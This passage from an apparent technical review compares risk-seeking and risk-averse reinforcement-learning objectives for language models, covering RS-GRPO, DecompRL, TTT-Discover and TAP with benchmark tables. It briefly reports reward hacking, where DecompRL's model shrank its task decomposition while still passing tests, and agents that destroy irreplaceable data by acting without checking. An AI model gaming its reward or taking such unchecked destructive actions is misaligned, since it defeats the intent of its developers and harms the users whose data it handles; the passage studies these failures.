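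A problem-by-problem comparison is consistent with the idea that RS-GRPO shifts effort from easy problems to hard ones. Across five of the benchmarks, 8% of problems went from never solved under GRPO to sometimes solved under RS-GRPO, and 3% went the other way. Another 3% went from always solved to usually solved, while 1% of the easy problems improved. With more than 256 attempts per problem, several GRPO models did worse than the untrained model. RS-GRPO corrected this for some of them, but not for Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B.

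The paper recommends β = 2 as a compromise. It also tests lowering β during training, switching to the average reward after an initial phase, and using a larger β for harder prompts. None of these gave a better pass@1 than a constant β of 2.

Yu and colleagues vary β within a single answer instead. They work with diffusion language models, which start from masked text and reveal several tokens at a time. Their β is highest while most of the current block of text is masked, and falls toward half that value as tokens are revealed. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way had a pass@1 of 9.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 3.9% with GRPO. Its pass@64 was about 10 points higher than with GRPO, a difference of only about three of the competition's 30 problems. Yu and colleagues also chose the schedule and the saved version of each model using the benchmark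 scores, so the gains would probably be smaller on new problems.

Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026), in *DecompRL*, use a positive β for programming. Their model divides a task into functions and writes several versions of each. With six functions and eight versions of each, 48 short pieces of code combine into 262,144 programs, which ordinary processors can test cheaply. If the training reward were the best score among all the programs, one correct program would be enough for the maximum, and no single piece would seem to matter. They therefore use a softened maximum,

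T log( average of exp(r/T) ),

which is the entropic value at β = 1/T. (They write β for T.) The advantage of a piece is this value for all tested programs minus its value for the programs that don't contain the piece.

On a coding benchmark with a budget of 5,000 tokens per problem, DecompRL solved 18% of problems and GRPO solved 29%. With 500,000 tokens, DecompRL solved 48% and GRPO solved 44%. DecompRL's objective applied to whole programs, without decomposition, solved 46%, so about half of the gain over GRPO at high budgets may come from the objective alone.

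### Searching for a single record

With more than two reward levels, the entropic objective can change which answers the model prefers. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, use it to search for new records in science and engineering. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains a language model on a single problem and keeps the best solution it produces. Risk seeking is a natural choice because the average quality of the other attempts doesn't matter. In each run, which costs about $500, the open model gpt-oss-120b writes 512 solutions at each of 50 steps. Many attempts start from an earlier solution.

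A constant β works poorly over such a run. Early on, a few solutions are far better than the rest, so a large β makes training unstable. Later, the improvements are so small that the advantages almost vanish. TTT-Discover therefore sets β separately for each group, raising it until the tilted distribution over the group's answers has a KL divergence of log 2 (about 0.693) from the uniform distribution.

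This is the divergence that would result from weighting the best half of the group equally and giving the rest no weight. For normally distributed rewards, this divergence makes β equal to 1.18 divided by their standard deviation. The resulting gradient has the same direction as that of an optimistic version of EVaR with α = 0.5, because EVaR also fixes a KL budget and lets β adjust. Multiplying every reward by 100 divides β by 100 and leaves the advantages unchanged.

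For a group with ten rewards of 7, nine of 10 and one of −10, the rule gives β = 1.31. The advantages, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues compute without the factor 1/β, are 1.32 for each 10, −0.96 for each 7 and −1.00 for the −10. A reliable but unremarkable 7 is penalized almost as much as the −10, which makes sense if only the best result matters.

In a competition to write fast code for graphics processors, TTT-Discover's program took 2,198 microseconds on Nvidia's A100, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. On the newer H100, the times were 1,161 and 1,371. The method also lowered the best known upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a question about splitting a set of integers in two, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. These were records as of January 2026. In a second code competition, the method did not beat the best human by a statistically significant margin, and in another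 mathematical problem its bound of 0.959 fell short of the known 0.961.

Further runs on the H100 task separate the objective from the rest of the method. The best human time was 1,371 microseconds.

| Training objective | Starts from earlier solutions | Best time in microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, β set for each group | yes | 1,203 |
| Entropic, β = 2 | yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | yes | 1,986 |
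| No training | yes | 2,061 |
| Entropic, β set for each group | no | 5,274 |
| Average reward | no | 5,329 |

Training on the average reward was hardly better than no training, and only the adaptive β beat the best human result. But the choice of objective made almost no difference when every attempt started from scratch. These are single runs, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that more tuning might improve the weaker versions. Sampling without training also worked well on some problems. The best of 25,600 such attempts at the Erdős problem reached 0.380906, which beat the earlier record.

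The search lost variety despite risk seeking. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) sorted the solutions from a smaller TTT-Discover setup by type of algorithm and found that variety fell to the equivalent of 1.6 equally common types. They then trained five versions of the model side by side and rewarded solutions on which the versions disagreed, with a larger bonus when β was high. This kept the equivalent of 2.7 types and improved the best result in three of four problems. They attribute the loss of variety to maximizing expected reward, but that can't be the whole explanation because TTT-Discover doesn't maximize it.

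### Rare accidents in ordinary tasks

Dong and colleagues use a negative β for agents that carry out harmless requests. In one of their tasks, a retailer asks the agent to delete three old price tables. One time in ten, the tables contain 1,126 prices that exist nowhere else. The agent can delete all three with a single command, or check first, which takes some effort.

Tasks like this have at least three reward levels: a quick success, a success after a check, and an accident. Suppose that in a group of 32 runs, four check and get 7, 25 act directly and get 10, and three act directly and get −10. GRPO, with the division by the standard deviation, and TAP, Dong and colleagues' method, give these advantages:

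| Method | Check | Quick success | Accident | Total for acting directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.13 | 0.39 | −3.06 | 0.52 |
| TAP | 0.97 | 0.99 | −9.54 | −3.88 |

GRPO favors acting directly and discourages the check. TAP does the opposite, which would be impossible with two reward levels.

### Keeping the tilt constant

An earlier entropic advantage would also punish the accidents heavily in this group, but its strength depends on the spread of the rewards. Write each reward as r = μ + σz, where μ is the group's mean, σ its standard deviation and z the standardized reward. The ratio of the weights of two answers is then

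exp(βσ(zᵢ − zⱼ)).

The tilt therefore depends on the product βσ. As training makes the answers to a prompt more alike, σ shrinks, and if β is fixed, the entropic advantage approaches the ordinary one.

TAP standardizes the rewards within each group to zᵢ before applying the exponential. With wᵢ = exp(βzᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(βzⱼ), the advantage is 1 − Gwᵢ, where G is the group size. The tilt stays the same throughout training, and Dong and colleagues use β = −2 for every model and task. Standardizing makes the units of the reward irrelevant, as TTT-Discover's KL budget does.

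It also changes what the objective means. On the original scale, TAP's risk aversion a is 2/σ, so it varies from group to group. For the risky action, σ is 6 and a is 0.33, which gives an entropic value of −3.13. The action's average reward is 8, so the risk premium, the average reward the agent would give up to avoid the risk, is about 11. For normally distributed rewards, the premium is exactly one standard deviation. Dong and colleagues describe β as the user's own risk aversion, but a user with exponential utility has a fixed a and cares less about risk when the stakes are small.

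One of the paper's tests shows how cautious this setting is. A simple learner chose among cash, US Treasury bills and the stock market, with rewards based on annual returns since 1927. With GRPO, it settled on stocks and earned an average return of 12.2%. With TAP, it chose Treasury bills 99.8% of the time and earned 3.3%. That choice may suit someone who needs the money next year, but few long-term savers would want it.

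Standardizing rewards creates another problem in groups without an accident. If 31 of 32 runs act directly and succeed and one run checks, the check has the lowest reward. It is 5.6 standard deviations below the mean, however small the difference in reward, and TAP gives it an advantage of about −31. If acting directly has a 10% chance of causing an accident, this happens in about 4% of groups with one check. In the other 96%, the check gets an advantage of about 1, so on average TAP still discourages a check that only one run in 32 tries. To encourage checking, TAP needs a model that already checks somewhat more often.

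### What TAP achieved

Dong and colleagues trained three small open models on two benchmarks, and one of those models on a third. They built SafeTask, which has 1,295 tasks from 64 areas of business, with a hazard present in 12.4% of runs on average. CAPE-Bench has pairs of tasks that differ in one hidden fact, such as who owns a file. In the retail part of τ-bench, the customer may withdraw a request when the agent asks for confirmation. In the table, harm is how often the agent causes damage in runs with a hazard, and completion is how often it finishes the task in runs without one.

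| Benchmark and model | Untrained: harm / completion | GRPO: harm / completion | TAP: harm / completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTask, Qwen3-8B | 91.6% / 96.7% | 99.7% / 99.7% | 66.5% / 99.0% |
| SafeTask, OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% / 88.2% | 99.3% / 98.9% | 81.6% / 94.1% |
| SafeTask, Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% / 95.9% | 99.0% / 99.5% | 56.9% / 94.8% |
| CAPE-Bench, Qwen3-8B | 31.2% / 64.8% | 86.3% / 85.9% | 0.0% / 94.9% |
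| CAPE-Bench, OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% / 66.3% | 86.1% / 84.6% | 27.9% / 74.6% |
| CAPE-Bench, Gemma-3-4B | 50.6% / 85.0% | 98.6% / 98.7% | 25.4% / 96.1% |
| τ-bench, Qwen3-8B | 51.2% / 16.3% | 55.2% / 13.7% | 3.1% / 20.0% |

TAP caused less harm than the untrained model and GRPO in every row, and it mostly kept completion high. It did best with Qwen3-8B on CAPE-Bench, where the agent learned to ask for permission almost every time.

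Harm on SafeTask remained serious after training. Qwen3-8B still caused damage in two thirds of the runs with a hazard, or roughly 8% of all runs. Over 16 runs of the same request, the chance of at least one accident was 59.8%, down from 81.2% before training. Telling the untrained OLMo-3-7B to be careful reduced its harm rate to 80.0%, slightly below the 81.6% with TAP, but its completion rate was also lower.

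How often hazards appeared during training may explain part of the difference. On CAPE-Bench and τ-bench, Dong and colleagues included a hazard in 40% of the training runs and adjusted the weights to match a rate of 10%. With hazards in 40% of runs, a group of 32 almost always contains at least one. On SafeTask they kept the natural rate, so some groups contained no accident, and training on those groups penalized the check.

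GRPO's poor results follow from the design of the rewards. Dong and colleagues kept a SafeTask task only if acting directly earned 0.03 to 0.30 more on average than the best safe plan, and on the other two benchmarks they set the penalty for checking so that acting directly earned 0.10 more. The SafeTask requests for two of the models also included an instruction to use as few tool calls as possible. A method that maximizes average reward should skip the check under these conditions. The experiment shows that TAP can learn a different preference from the same rewards, but it doesn't show that ordinary training makes agents less safe in general.

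The models mostly kept their general skills, and instruction-following scores fell by at most 0.6 points. However, on one test of recognizing when no available tool applied to a request, Gemma-3-4B's score fell from 50.8% to 37.5%, which is a worrying side effect for an agent that is supposed to be careful.

The user of a TAP model can't change β after training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) address this problem for CVaR by training one model for a range of α, the share of worst answers that CVaR averages over. The user can then choose α for each application.

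### Would a larger penalty do the same?

The obvious alternative is to keep maximizing the average reward but penalize accidents more heavily. Dong and colleagues multiplied the negative rewards by 4 and by 8 and retrained with GRPO. They also tried the entropic advantage without standardizing it. The table shows harm on SafeTask.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
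| GRPO, penalty × 4 | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| GRPO, penalty × 8 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Entropic, not standardized | 71.9% | 90.8% | 99.6% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 81.6% | 56.9% |

Standardizing was essential for Gemma-3-4B and made only a modest difference for Qwen3-8B.

Dong and colleagues attribute the failure of larger penalties to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The advantage of a single accident in a group of 32 can't fall below −5.6, however large the penalty. The penalty has no effect on groups without an accident, which continue to discourage the check. But this argument doesn't show that larger penalties have no effect overall. In the group of 32 above, changing the accident's reward from −10 to −80 would be enough to make GRPO reinforce the check.

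Dong and colleagues didn't test a larger penalty without the division, though they acknowledge that it could favor the safe plan with raw rewards. On a SafeTask task with a 10% hazard and the median penalty of 0.70, multiplying the penalty by 8 lowers the average reward of acting directly by about 0.49. That is more than the lead acting directly had over the safe plan, so a method that maximizes the plain average should then learn to check.

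Because the agent gets only one reward per run, the entropic objective amounts to replacing the reward r on each prompt with its exponential utility. The practical choice is between setting a penalty for every kind of accident and setting one parameter that gives all bad outcomes more weight.

### When the reward is wrong

Whether β is positive or negative, a few answers get most of the influence, so errors in their rewards do more harm. With a positive β, the danger is a score that is too high. If one answer in 16 passes a checker, β = 2 more than doubles its weight. An answer that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning gets the same boost as one with sound reasoning.

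TTT-Discover's results show a milder form of the problem: the score is accurate but incomplete. The organizers of the code competition noted that its winning program stores numbers at low precision. The rules allowed this, but it could make calculations unstable in full-scale use. Another TTT-Discover program, which removes noise from measurements of gene activity, scored 0.71 on a benchmark where the best earlier method scored 0.64. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed it, warned that better scores on such benchmarks may not lead to new biological insights.

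Decugis and colleagues describe a different kind of failure as reward hacking. During training, their model divided tasks into fewer and fewer functions. With a single function, it would be writing whole programs again and would lose the advantage of recombining pieces. The reward still required programs to pass the tests, but it didn't preserve the division into functions that the method needs. They say in one place that a more risk-seeking setting delays this decline and in another that it speeds it up.

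With a negative β, false alarms are the most damaging reward errors. If TAP's reward wrongly marks one of 32 otherwise equal runs as harmful, that run gets an advantage of −31 and the others get 1 each. Dong and colleagues corrected five labels in CAPE-Bench's official checker before using it.

Missing penalties are harder to notice. TAP discourages refusing a task or leaving it unfinished because those outcomes also get low rewards. But if a harmful action is rewarded as a success, it ranks among the best outcomes in its group, and a more negative β won't change that.
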